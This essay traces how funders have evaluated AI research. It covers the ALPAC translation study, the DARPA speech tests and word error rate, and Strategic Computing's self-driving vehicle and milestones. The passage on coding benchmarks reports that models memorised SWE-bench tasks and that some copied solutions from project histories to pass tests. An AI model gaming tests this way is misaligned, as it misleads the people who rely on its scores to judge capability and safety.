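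It found no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a government translation bureau, had about 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The government spent about $13 million a year on all translation, and over ten years it had spent about $20 million on machine translation and closely related subjects.

### Quality, speed and cost

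The government had no reliable way to measure the quality of a translation, so Carroll designed one. He took four passages from a Russian book, *Machine and Thought*, and obtained six English versions of each, three by people and three by computers. He drew 36 sentences at random from each passage, or 144 in all. His raters were 18 Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian and 18 English speakers who read scientific Russian well. Each rater saw a given sentence in only one of the six versions and did not know whether a person or a machine had translated it.

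The raters scored each sentence for intelligibility, from 1 for hopeless to 9 for perfectly clear. To measure accuracy, Carroll then showed them the original sentence, or a careful English translation if they didn't read Russian, and asked how much this added to what they had understood. If it added a lot, the translation had lost or distorted the meaning.

Raters who knew no Russian gave the human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a reader could grasp the general idea only after considerable study. The six versions ranked in almost the same order for accuracy. Some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human ones, so a demonstrator could have made the machines look good by choosing which sentences to show.

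Carroll's experiment was in effect a shared test, and it was better than most later ones because it used real text, blind rating and human competitors. It also gave future researchers a scale for measuring progress, but the committee ran the experiment only once.

Machine translation was also slow. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division ran the largest service, in which people corrected the computer's output (post-editing). An average document took 109 days. Outside contractors usually took 65 days plus 1.3 days for every 1,000 Russian words, or about 75 days for a document of average length. Most of the delay came from queues, post-editing and production rather than from the computer.

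Whether machine translation was cheaper than human translation depends on the comparison. Post-edited machine translation cost the Air Force about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while its own staff translators cost $40, outside contractors $33 and JPRS $21.60. Hutchins (2014), a historian of machine translation, writes that the committee found machines twice as expensive as people. That is roughly right for JPRS, since the $36 excluded overheads, but the machine was slightly cheaper than the Air Force's own translators.

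Unedited output was much cheaper, at $7.63 per 1,000 Russian words, but it took about twice as long to read. The committee therefore worked out how many readers a document could have before their lost time cancelled the saving. It valued a reader's time at $10 an hour and put the extra reading time at 0.08 hours per 1,000 words, so each reader cost the agency another 80 cents:

saving = $21.60 − $7.63 − ($0.80 × number of readers)

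Machine translation saves $13.17 per 1,000 words when a text has one reader. The saving falls to 37 cents with 17 readers and becomes a loss of 43 cents with 18. One agency sent out about 90 per cent of its translations in 175 copies, which at one reader per copy gives a loss of $126.03 per 1,000 words.

The committee made several slips in this calculation. It printed a loss of $127.03 for 175 readers, and for 80 readers it printed $40.13 where the formula gives $50.03. It divided a salary of $12,000 by 220 working days and got $60 instead of $54.55. It also combined costs per 1,000 Russian words with reading times per 1,000 English words, although it estimated that 1,000 Russian words become 1,350 English ones. Correcting the daily salary and the reading times moves the break-even point to between 14 and 15 readers, which makes little difference if every document has 175.

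But 175 copies may have had fewer than 175 readers. The committee worried about translations that nobody reads, and if only one copy in ten was read, machine translation would roughly break even. In the committee's own model agency, 50 analysts each read 1,000 Russian words a day for 220 days. The committee put the agency's yearly consumption at 11 million words, which is correct only if no two analysts read the same document. With one reader per document, machine translation would save about $145,000 a year under the formula.

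The case against unedited output must therefore be that its quality is poor. Carroll's ratings support this, and the committee also knew of two attempts to give analysts unedited output, both of which had proved unsatisfactory.

The case against post-editing is also stronger on cost. The committee had 23 translators do similar work from scratch and by correcting machine output, and they averaged 8.7 words a minute with both methods. The four fastest fell from 16.3 words a minute to 10.4 when they post-edited, while the four slowest rose from 5.3 to 8.5. But an agency could have hired faster translators instead of using a machine to help slow ones, since so many translators were looking for work.

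### A young field and an immediate use

The committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended that the government support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science and judge it without regard to practical translation. Pierce put the cost at $2.5 million to $3 million a year for four or five centres. He thought some of the work had to be large in scale because experiments with miniature models of language had been "seriously deceptive". The committee also recommended practical work to make human translation faster and cheaper, including better methods of evaluation and computer-made glossaries. In trials at a West German military agency, translators with ordinary reference works took on average 66 per cent longer than those with a glossary specific to the text.

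One objection is that the committee judged a young field by its immediate usefulness. Victor Yngve, who worked in the field at MIT, agreed with Pierce that machine translation without post-editing served no useful purpose at the time. But he was convinced that fully automatic translation would eventually be feasible and economical, though he thought nobody could predict how soon researchers would acquire the basic knowledge. Hutchins adds that the early systems, despite their disappointing output, satisfied many people who needed information quickly.

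The committee's defenders can reply that the agencies had been paying for a product, so it was fair to check whether they were getting one. The committee didn't apply the same standard to linguistics, and it agreed with Yngve that researchers should press on "in the name of science". This defence is a good reply to the charge that the committee misunderstood basic research. The committee was also right about the near future, since useful translation of general text was still many years away.

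The reply is weaker on the need for translation, because the committee measured that need at 1960s prices. One free translation programme received five times as many requests as it could meet. The committee dismissed this evidence, arguing that people will always want more of almost anything free. But a good translation machine would have brought the price of translation close to nothing, and people now use such machines to read web pages and messages that they would never have paid someone to translate.

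The committee also failed to protect the research it approved of. The academy's policy committee feared that the report, read in isolation, might end support for computational linguistics, and it sent Pierce's estimate with a covering letter. According to Hutchins (1996), most funded research on language processing at the time was in practice full-scale machine translation, so a funder that stopped paying for machine translation would also stop paying for most of the science. He dates the end of substantial American funding for machine translation to the report and says the gap lasted some twenty years. Nelson (1967), reporting in *Science*, found only a few American institutions with projects, including the University of Texas, Georgetown University and the CIA.

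### Five years of speech understanding

ARPA took a different approach to speech by setting goals before it paid for the main research. In 1971, a study group under Allen Newell specified what a successful system should be able to do in 1976. The Speech Understanding Research programme then funded several laboratories to build such a system. Harpy, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, achieved the best result.

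| Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Connected speech from many cooperative speakers | Connected speech from men and women |
| Vocabulary of 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| A limited task and a highly artificial grammar | Requests for documents, in a fixed grammar |
| Semantic error below 10 per cent | 5 per cent |
| A few times slower than speech, on a computer performing 100 million instructions a second | About ten times faster than the target |

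Semantic error is the share of sentences to which the system responds wrongly. A program that misses "the" but fetches the right document has made no semantic error.

The other systems did less well. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues report in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* that Hearsay-II, also from Carnegie Mellon, correctly interpreted 90 per cent of its test sentences. However, it ran between 2 and 20 times slower than Harpy. HWIM, built by the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, understood about half of its test sentences, and a system from the System Development Corporation understood about a quarter.

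These percentages do not rank the systems, because each laboratory had considerable freedom in choosing its task and grammar. Erman and colleagues give the example of a listener who can't tell "till" from "tell" or "rings" from "brings", and so must choose among four phrases, such as "till Bob rings" and "tell Bob brings". If the grammar allows only one of the four, a computer can identify the phrase without distinguishing the sounds. Harpy's grammar allowed an average of about 33 next words at each point in a sentence, while HWIM's allowed nearly 200. HWIM answered questions about a travel budget in fairly general English, so its lower score may reflect a harder task as much as a worse program.

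Harpy's builders had compiled every sentence its grammar permitted into one large network of sounds. The program searched for the path through the network that best matched the recording, dropping unpromising paths as it went. This kept the combinatorial explosion under control, but Harpy could not correctly recognise any sentence outside the network.

The researchers believed they had met the targets, and the 1971 wording gave them a strong case, since the study group had asked for an artificial grammar. ARPA's managers were disappointed. By later accounts, they had hoped for something like a system that could take spoken orders from a pilot, but the one they got understood people only if they phrased their requests in prescribed ways. Harpy had also met its speed target only on paper, for a computer far faster than the ones the laboratories owned. ARPA let the programme end in 1976 and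 did not fund the five-year continuation the researchers wanted.

The programme had numerical targets, but people still disagreed about whether it had succeeded. The study group had fixed the vocabulary size and the error rate, but not how restrictive the grammar could be or which sentences everyone would be tested on. A laboratory could therefore reach 90 per cent accuracy either by improving its program or by using a more restrictive grammar.

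### One set of recordings for every laboratory

The agency, by then called DARPA, returned to speech recognition in the 1980s with much stricter testing. In *Emerging trends*, a tribute to the DARPA programme manager Charles Wayne, Church (2017) blames the earlier funding shortage on Pierce, who had accused both machine translation and speech recognition of glamour and deceit. Wayne responded with regular evaluations. A talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011) dates the formal evaluations from 1987 and describes their original purpose as "an attempt to ensure against fraud".

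Wayne probably doesn't deserve all the credit. The foreword to a DARPA speech workshop in March 1987 names a Commander Sears as manager of the speech recognition programme. Performance evaluation and the need for shared data were already prominent on the workshop's agenda. The National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, took part alongside universities and companies.

From 1988 Wayne ran the evaluations regularly. They worked as follows:

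1. Every laboratory received the same recordings, with correct transcripts, to develop and train its system. In the early tests, speakers read out queries about naval ships from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words.
2. The organisers held back other recordings, which no laboratory had heard, for the test.
3. Each laboratory ran its system on the test recordings and returned the output.
4. The Bureau of Standards scored all the output by the same rule.

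The rule was word error rate. The scorer lines up the system's output with a correct transcript and counts the substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (extra words):

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the correct transcript

Suppose a speaker says "show me the two ships that left the harbour yesterday", and the system prints "show me the chips that left at the harbour yesterday". It has deleted "two", substituted "chips" for "ships" and inserted "at". That makes three errors in a ten-word sentence, or a word error rate of 30 per cent. A system that prints many extra words can score above 100 per cent.

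In 1989 Kai-Fu Lee of Carnegie Mellon reported results for Sphinx, a system that used statistical models of speech sounds and could recognise speech from people it had not been trained on. On the naval task, which had a vocabulary of 997 words, its word error rate was about 4 per cent with a tight grammar, 6 per cent with a looser one and 29 per cent with no grammar. Because the program and vocabulary were the same in all three cases, the results showed how much of the accuracy came from the grammar. This had been impossible to tell when Harpy and HWIM were given different tests.

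This arrangement gave funders reason to trust the results, because a contractor could not choose flattering sentences or mark its own work. Regular tests also let programme managers discover that an approach was failing before five years had passed. When one laboratory did much better than the rest on the same recordings, the others had good reason to find out why and copy its methods. The AAAS abstract describes the tests as an "extraordinarily effective" way to foster technical communication, although their original purpose had been defensive.

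Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, go further and claim that no other sort of programme could have been funded in America at the time. That is surely too strong, since DARPA's Strategic Computing programme was already funding AI on the basis of milestones and demonstrations. The claim may well be true of speech recognition, where DARPA had been disappointed once before.

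It is also hard to say how much of the later progress came from the tests. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in a preview of an article by Wayne and the linguist Mark Liberman, credits DARPA's quantitative objectives, strong multiyear funding and common tests. It also mentions growing data and computing power. Wayne had an interest in the programme's reputation, but even he does not attribute the progress to testing alone in his own account.

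### How tests wear out

A shared test becomes less useful as systems approach a perfect score, so DARPA set harder tasks. *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark*, a chart based on data from the measurement laboratory, shows the tests from 1988 onward. They began with read speech and a 1,000-word vocabulary, then moved on to vocabularies of 5,000 and 20,000 words and to spontaneous, conversational and broadcast speech.

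Public test questions and answers can also leak into a model's training data, and the model's score will then partly measure memory. Both problems affected SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of how well AI models write software. Each task gives a model a report of a fault in one of 12 public software projects and the code from before programmers fixed it. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the fault is fixed. In 2024 the AI company OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 tasks from an earlier version and kept 500 of them.

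The best score reached 80.9 per cent, after rising only six points in six months. OpenAI then examined 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that reviewers found serious faults in 82 of them, or 59.4 per cent. Some hidden tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair with a different name would fail. The reviewers had started with tasks that were hard for a model, so the proportion does not apply to all 500 tasks in the test, but the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16 per cent of it. If nobody could solve those tasks honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent, only slightly more than the best models.

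OpenAI also found leakage. It used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do this from a task's identification number alone. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them mentioned an option that the hidden tests required but the task description did not explicitly ask for. The faulty tests lowered scores and leakage raised them, and nobody could tell from a score how large either effect was.

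In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on the test and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which software, with a researcher's final check, identified 200 broken tasks and human engineers identified 249. The company estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that scored 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. This is possible because some of the hidden tests accepted incomplete repairs.

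OpenAI sells models that compete on these tests, so it has an interest in which tests stay in use. But others had found similar problems. The research group Epoch AI labels the older test "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of that test's successor, judged 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

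Speech recognition was easier to test than software repair because DARPA could record new speakers whenever it needed fresh material, and a spoken sentence usually has one correct transcript. A software fault can have many correct repairs, so a scoring rule that accepts only one of them will reject good work. OpenAI's audit of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified found errors that three expert reviewers per task had missed in 2024, which suggests that even careful preparation does not guarantee a sound test. Such errors matter most where people use the scores to decide whether a model is safe to release, as OpenAI does.

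Word error rate counts a missing "not" the same as a missing "the", although dropping "not" reverses the meaning of an order and dropping "the" hardly matters. The 1971 programme had at least tried to measure whether a computer understood a request. The 1988 tests measured whether it got the words right, and DARPA got more reliable scores partly because these tests demanded less of the systems.

Researchers in machine translation have since found a way to avoid some of these problems. Graham, writing for the OECD, describes contests in which the organisers collect new documents that the competitors have not seen, and large numbers of people rate the translations without knowing which system produced them. Carroll's raters worked in much the same way in the 1960s. The method is expensive, and a funder that relies on it has to keep paying for new documents because competitors will have seen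 the old ones.

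## Milestones and demonstrations in DARPA's Strategic Computing programme

In the late 1980s, DARPA gave all its speech laboratories the same test. Most of its other AI contractors had to meet milestones, which are results promised for set dates, and they usually staged demonstrations to show that they had done so. Milestones and demonstrations were central to Strategic Computing, a programme that ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost just over $1 billion.

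*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) gives the fullest account of the programme. The programme's showpiece was a self-driving vehicle, which passed its main demonstrations for two and a half years before DARPA stopped developing it. Funders that rely on milestones need to understand how a project could pass them and still be dropped.

### Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's timetable

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, thought in the early 1980s that microchips, computer architecture and AI were all ready for rapid progress. In September 1982 he proposed six years of research costing up to $730 million. He was sure military uses would follow, but he refused to predict exactly what they would be or when. He liked to compare the research to the expedition of Lewis and Clark, who would not have needed to set out if they had already known what they would find.

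Robert Cooper, DARPA's director and a former head of a NASA space centre, wanted named applications with target dates and milestones along the way. He needed them to get money from Congress, but he also believed in technology pull, which means using a demanding application to force progress in the research it depends on. For example, if the army was expecting a vehicle that could see, vision researchers would have to solve the problems preventing it.

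Kahn objected that nobody can tell in advance which line of research will reach a distant goal, so a fixed target may keep a project on a bad route. This is a good argument against rigid dates, but it gives a funder no way to decide when to abandon an unproductive line of research, whereas Cooper's milestones at least provided one.

In 1983, while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had the computer scientist Lynn Conway rewrite the proposal with a small team. The plan that DARPA issued that October arranged the programme as a pyramid. From the bottom up, its layers were:

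1. Infrastructure, such as networks and computers for researchers.
2. Microelectronics.
3. Computer architectures, especially machines in which many processors work in parallel.
4. AI, which meant vision, speech, natural language and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists).
5. Three military applications: an Autonomous Land Vehicle for the army, a Pilot's Associate for the air force and a battle management system for the navy.

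The plan's overall goal was machine intelligence. It also had timetables for every part of the programme from 1984 to 1993. Kahn had gathered the dates from researchers around the country, whom he asked to be ambitious without promising the impossible.

Kahn expected progress to come from the bottom of the pyramid, and Cooper expected demand to come from the top. A funder can encourage both at once, so Roland and Shiman seem to go too far when they say that the pyramid and the timetables expressed incompatible ideas of research. The timing was a more serious defect. Work on the applications was to start at about the same time as the research they needed, so an engineer who began building the vehicle in 1984 had to use parts that were on sale in 1984. The vehicle's dates were reliable only if better parts were certain to arrive on schedule, and research with such certain results would not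 have been very daring. According to a draft from July 1983, success depended on "technological breakthroughs", and the final plan did not explain how results would get from one layer of the pyramid to the next.

### The computing power the vehicle needed

The plan described an uncrewed reconnaissance vehicle that could cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. It would plan its own route, navigate by landmarks, avoid obstacles, inspect its target and report back. DARPA estimated what this would require and compared that with the technology of the day.

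| Requirement | Needed for the vehicle | Available in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions per second for vision | 10 to 100 billion | 30 to 40 million |
| Rules in the expert system | About 6,500 | About 2,000 |
| Rules applied per second | 7,000 | 50 to 100 |

Vision needed computers 250 to 3,300 times faster than those available, and the expert system had to run 70 to 140 times faster. The equipment also had to fit into 6 to 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt of power.

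Processing speed mattered because a vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers almost 17 metres every second. If its computer takes two seconds to interpret a picture, the vehicle travels 33 metres in that time.

These estimates were a strength of the plan because they showed openly how large the gap was, and anyone could check later whether computers that fast had been built. But they covered only the part of the problem that people knew how to measure. A fast computer still needs a method for telling a road from a shadow, and nobody could work out such a method from an estimate of instructions per second. Roland and Shiman conclude that by the end of the programme the machines could process the pictures, but the software could not interpret them as quickly and accurately as a person.

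### The researchers' dates and Kelly's

Kahn had originally suggested an underwater vehicle, which would have had no terrain to cross and few obstacles to avoid. The navy already had secret research on underwater navigation, so DARPA chose a land vehicle for the army instead, which made the programme's vision problem much harder.

Clinton Kelly, an engineer with a background in robotics, managed the applications. He and Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, asked experienced vision researchers what schedule would be reasonable. Kelly thought their answers were far too cautious and told Roland and Shiman that he "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected strongly, and he settled on a compromise that he considered too easy and they considered too hard. Ohlander called the vehicle "a real stretch", much more of one than the other two applications.

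Here the researchers promised less than the funder wanted, which reversed the usual positions. Kelly had a reason to want more, since an application that researchers can already build does not drive the development of new technology. But a deliberately tight deadline is a poor basis for interim review. The funder cannot tell whether a contractor that misses it has done badly or was given an unreasonable date, and has to ask what a contractor that meets it gave up to do so.

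DARPA hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta in August 1984 to build the vehicle, for $10.6 million over 42 months. The University of Maryland supplied the first vision software. Most of the research intended for the vehicle started later. Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Rochester received their vision contracts in January 1985, five other laboratories got theirs between February and August, and another three got theirs well into 1986. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology signed in August 1985, after the vehicle's first public demonstration.

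### One kilometre in May 1985

DARPA added that demonstration to the schedule in late 1984 and asked for it to be held the following May, six months before the first one it had planned. Roland and Shiman suggest that the agency may have wanted it to coincide with budget hearings in Congress.

Martin Marietta had no time to wait for new technology. It put a fibreglass shell on an eight-wheeled chassis and installed a video camera, a commercial image processor and several small Intel computers. The vehicle followed the road in four steps:

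1. The image processor enhanced the camera's pictures.
2. A vision program traced the edges of the road and calculated a line of points along its centre.
3. A reasoning program compared these points with earlier ones, to catch mistakes, and plotted a path.
4. A control program compared the vehicle's position with the path and corrected the steering.

The rules were lenient. The course was about a kilometre of paved, mostly straight road with no obstacles. If the vision program failed, the vehicle could drive on stored data for up to a quarter of the distance.

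The autonomous vehicle covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 kilometres an hour, a slow walking pace. Vision controlled it for 870 metres, 86 per cent of the way, though a spectator at the roadside could not have told when it was driving without vision. DARPA announced that it had driven 100 times faster than any previous autonomous vehicle, which may well have been true, and getting the parts to work together in nine months was good engineering. But the demonstration tested almost nothing that the programme's vision contractors had been hired to discover.

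The next demonstration, in November 1985, was a better test. DARPA no longer allowed the vehicle to drive blind, and the course included a sharp curve and a T-junction, where it had to stop, turn round and go back. Martin Marietta added a laser scanner to measure distances, and the vehicle passed.

### What the demonstrations crowded out

The vehicle kept getting faster. Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), who had worked in the agency's computing office, report its cross-country results in *DARPA's Impact on AI*, and Roland and Shiman report its results on the road.

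| Date | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | A kilometre of mostly straight road, partly blind | Average of 3.5 km/h |
| November 1985 | Straights, a sharp curve and a T-junction, with vision throughout | Passed; required speeds were 3 km/h on the curve and up to 10 km/h on the straights |
| From August 1987 | Several kilometres of open country with isolated obstacles | Up to 5 km/h; about 75 per cent of runs completed |
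| November 1987 | Road with plastic rubbish bins in the way | Average of 14 km/h and top speed of 20 km/h; up to 8 km/h around the bins |

The vehicle reached a twelfth of the planned top speed on open country, where the army would have needed to use it. Its results on roads look more impressive, and most of the public demonstrations took place on roads.

The vision software behind these figures was very fragile. It behaved differently from month to month and even from one test to the next. In autumn, glare from the low sun on polished pebbles in the tarmac interfered with the camera. Mud left by other vehicles hid the edges of the road. Maryland's first road-following program sometimes calculated that the road folded back under itself. Its replacement assumed that the ground was flat, and the program after that could handle hills but not curves. The engineers had expected to find one good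 method, but each kind of road seemed to need its own.

A research team might have stopped to work on this important discovery, but Martin Marietta had another demonstration to prepare. The company began work on the June 1986 demonstration in December 1985, only weeks after the last one, and ran more than 400 tests in the final two months. DARPA also added a yearly preview of each demonstration. Engineers increasingly built what the next demonstration course required. For example, one subcontractor's program for avoiding obstacles worked on roads but was useless in a car park.

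DARPA had also meant the vehicle to be a test bed for the university laboratories, and this function suffered most. The vehicle was usually busy, its computers did not run the operating system that academics used, and Martin Marietta was not connected to the ARPANET, the network over which researchers could have sent their software. The speed targets also hindered research, because some problems, such as how best to divide a picture into road, grass and sky, are easier to study on a vehicle that is barely moving. Chuck Thorpe of Carnegie Mellon feared that DARPA's scientific goals would be "subverted in favor of engineering and demos".

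On 6 November 1987, the day after the vehicle's most successful demonstration so far, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers visited Martin Marietta's site near Denver. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the company's efforts but called the programme "too much demo-driven". He complained that much of its work was "shopping" for existing techniques that would get the vehicle through the next course. DARPA dropped the milestones on the panel's advice and kept the vehicle only as a test bed. Few researchers used it, the army showed little interest, and DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988. The first phase had cost over $13 million.

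Kanade was not a neutral judge, because his university had a rival vehicle. But the panel had noticed something that four successful demonstrations had obscured, because its members knew how the software behaved on unprepared roads.

Congress and a new deficit-reduction law also cut the 1986 budget of DARPA's computing offices by almost a third, and several applications, including the vehicle, did not get all the parallel computers they had expected. Cooper therefore never got to test technology pull quite as he had planned. But the cuts cannot explain the early trouble, because the demonstrations were already displacing research in 1985.

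### Carnegie Mellon's slow van

Ohlander had worried from the start that the company building the vehicle would be too busy to try out risky software. He was also curious to see what a university could do with much less money. In May 1985 Carnegie Mellon offered to convert two Chevrolet vans into mobile laboratories for less than $1.2 million. Budget cuts reduced the order to one van, which the university named Navlab and was testing by early 1986.

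Navlab carried its computers, its sensors and several graduate students, who could find and correct faults on the spot. In early tests it moved at 10 centimetres a second, about a tenth of the speed of Martin Marietta's vehicle in its first demonstration. The researchers had no yearly speed target, so they could use methods that were accurate but slow and hope that faster computers would come along. They also sent Martin Marietta software for planning paths and detecting obstacles, which helped the larger vehicle improve in 1987.

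According to the Good Science Project, in 1988 the graduate student Dean Pomerleau published a way of steering the Navlab van with a neural network, which he had trained on about 1,200 simulated pictures of roads. In 1995 a later Navlab, running a newer system that combined this approach with an explicit model of the road, steered itself for 98 per cent of a journey from Washington to San Diego. Strategic Computing deserves only part of the credit, because later programmes paid for some of the work and, as Roland and Shiman note, Strategic Computing had discounted neural networks.

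Navlab also failed at one of the jobs DARPA had given it. Carnegie Mellon was supposed to combine all the other laboratories' vision software into a single system, but it soon found that components written elsewhere were hard to connect and often worked badly outdoors, so it wrote its own. Freedom from demonstrations had improved the research, but a dozen independent laboratories were still not producing compatible components.

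### The pilot's assistant and the navy's planners

The Pilot's Associate was to be an electronic crew member for fighter aircraft. It would watch the aircraft's systems, assess threats, suggest tactics, revise the mission plan and respond to spoken commands. The air force wanted it, and in 1986 DARPA gave $13.2 million to a team under Lockheed and $8.8 million to one under McDonnell. The companies paid half the costs because they hoped to win the contract for a new fighter.

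In a simulator in March 1988, Lockheed's system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned a mission and advised a pilot on evasive action. The Good Science Project reports that it needed 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flight. The demonstration was informative because everyone knew the system was not running in real time and could see how much faster it had to become.

DARPA then told the air force to stop experimenting and produce something it could soon install in an existing aircraft. Lockheed chose safer technology to meet the new demand. At the last demonstration, in June 1992, officials declared an unqualified success. Carl Lizza, an air force scientist who had worked on the project, thought the cockpit displays were "anything but intelligent or intuitive". No such system was in operational use by the end of the decade.

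When Lockheed first connected its five expert systems, each followed its own strategy and they gave the pilot conflicting advice. The team solved this with a shared map of the pilot's goals and plans, which Brachman and colleagues count among the project's achievements. But nobody had a general method for recognising an enemy's manoeuvre and predicting where it would lead, so faster computers would not have been enough to save the project.

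The navy's project at Pearl Harbor did much better. DARPA set up a test room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters and fed it the same data as the headquarters, but isolated it so that mistakes could not affect real ships. Naval officers tried each version of the software and told the programmers what was wrong with it. The first expert system, which tracked the readiness of ships and helped to assign them, went into the test room in June 1986. By 1987 the navy was using it routinely, and it did in 90 minutes work that usually took the staff 15 hours.

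That is a tenfold saving of time on a task the navy already had to do, but it does not show that the resulting assignments were better. The system was also only one of five planned. DARPA's contractors started the second almost a year late and the other three later still. A related system aboard the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson also impressed the navy, though it could not keep up with events in real time. Its designers at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearance, so they had to develop it with invented data.

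Roland and Shiman call the Pearl Harbor project the most successful of the original applications and a model for passing research on to its users. The navy had a much easier problem, since ships' reports arrive as text and numbers, and a staff officer can wait an hour for an answer. But the arrangement left little opportunity for flattering demonstrations, because the builders had no control over what the fleet did each day, and the people judging the system had to do the work themselves if it failed.

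### DART and the claim that it repaid everything

American forces used DART, a planning program that was not in the 1983 plan, to schedule the transport of troops and equipment during the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a widely used textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, says that DART produced in hours plans that would once have taken weeks. It also repeats a statement by DARPA that this one application more than repaid the agency's 30 years of investment in AI, but gives no figure for the savings or the investment.

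According to Roland and Shiman's history, DARPA's computing office had $47 million for AI and robotics in 1987, and 30 years at that rate would come to about $1.4 billion. The actual total was probably lower in the dollars of the time, because early budgets, such as Project MAC's, were tiny, but adjusting for inflation would raise it. To repay the investment, DART would therefore have had to save at least several hundred million dollars, and perhaps more than a billion.

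The saving claimed for DART is not absurd, since moving an army overseas is extremely expensive. But faster planning mainly saves planners' salaries, which could not come near such a sum. The rest would have to come from using fewer ships and aircraft, or from using them sooner. To show that, an evaluator would have to compare the actual deployment with the one that older methods would have produced, then subtract the cost of building and running DART. The evaluator would also have to separate the contribution of AI from that of an up-to-date database and a good screen display, which might have saved a lot of time on their own.

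The claim may be true, but without those figures it is DARPA's opinion of its own record, and a funder should not use it to justify a new programme. Even a correct total would be weak evidence that Strategic Computing met its milestones, because a few very profitable results can cover the cost of a portfolio in which most projects fail.

### Which goals the programme met

The layers beneath the applications had goals of their own, and the results there varied widely.

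| Area | Goal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Recognise 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker | Met by the end of the programme |
| Natural language | Let officers question a computer in ordinary English | Milestones for vocabulary and error rate exceeded |
| Vision | Reconnaissance in a changing environment by 1993 | Goal dropped in 1987 |
| Expert systems | A general tool for building them in any subject | Not achieved; programmers built a separate system for each subject |
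| Computer architecture | Fast machines with many processors | Several machines built; one performed 2 to 10 billion calculations a second by 1988 |

Milestones seem to have worked best in speech and natural language, where they measured the research itself. A programme manager could follow vocabulary and error rates from year to year, and a contractor could hardly improve them without improving the software. The vehicle's milestones measured its speed on a prepared course, and Martin Marietta could increase that speed through better engineering without solving the vision problem. Vision may simply have been harder than speech. No choice of milestones would have changed that, but better ones would have shown it earlier.

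DARPA paid two companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, to write a general expert-system tool that programmers could adapt to any subject. The expert systems failed because knowledge of one subject turned out to be little help with the next, a problem similar to the vehicle's trouble with roads. Lighthill had made a similar observation about AI programs in 1972.

The parallel computers were the programme's clearest technical success, but their commercial success was limited. The best-known maker, Thinking Machines, went bankrupt in 1994. John Alic points out in *Computer technology*, his 2003 review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, that 90 per cent of the company's massively parallel machines had gone to federal agencies or defence contractors. By the time of the bankruptcy, DARPA had quietly let the goal of machine intelligence lapse and moved the computers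 into a programme for high-performance computing.

### The historians' verdict and the veterans' reply

Roland and Shiman judge that DARPA's managers developed some good components but "failed to connect them in a system". They advise funders of basic research to aim for a broad range of capabilities and let others connect them, which is close to what Kahn had wanted. They also write that, contrary to Cooper's theory, the land vehicle stifled technology instead of pulling it, and used up money that would have been better spent on research.

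The Good Science Project draws on the same history but judges the vehicle more favourably, arguing that it may have done more for research than the other two applications combined. DARPA's annual budget for computer vision rose from $2 million or $3 million to $8 million or $9 million when the programme began, and researchers had to test their ideas outdoors for the first time. Both points are sound, but Navlab offered the same outdoor experience without yearly demonstrations. The best argument for the public vehicle is probably political, since Congress might not have paid for Navlab alone.

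Most veterans of the programme told Roland and Shiman that it had made a historic contribution to computing. Brachman and colleagues claim less in print, conceding that the vehicle and the Pilot's Associate "did not succeed" but saying that these projects prepared the way for later ones. Their main evidence is a series of driverless car races that DARPA held from 2004. In the first, none of the 15 finalists got further than nine miles along a 142-mile desert course. Eighteen months later a Stanford University car won on a 132-mile course, and the team's leader went on to start Google's self-driving car project.

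The races show that DARPA was right to think the goal was reachable. They are weak evidence for the 1983 plan, because the winner came 17 years after the cancellation and relied heavily on machine learning. They do support a different kind of demonstration, in which DARPA set one course for all the teams and paid only for winning. DARPA therefore had no need to relax the rules when every car failed in 2004.

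Alic thinks it would be "misleading" to call Strategic Computing a failure. It mixed research with development, its goals kept changing, and few measures suit such a programme. He also complains that the historians don't say how much DARPA and other agencies were already spending on similar work, which makes it hard to tell what the extra billion dollars bought.

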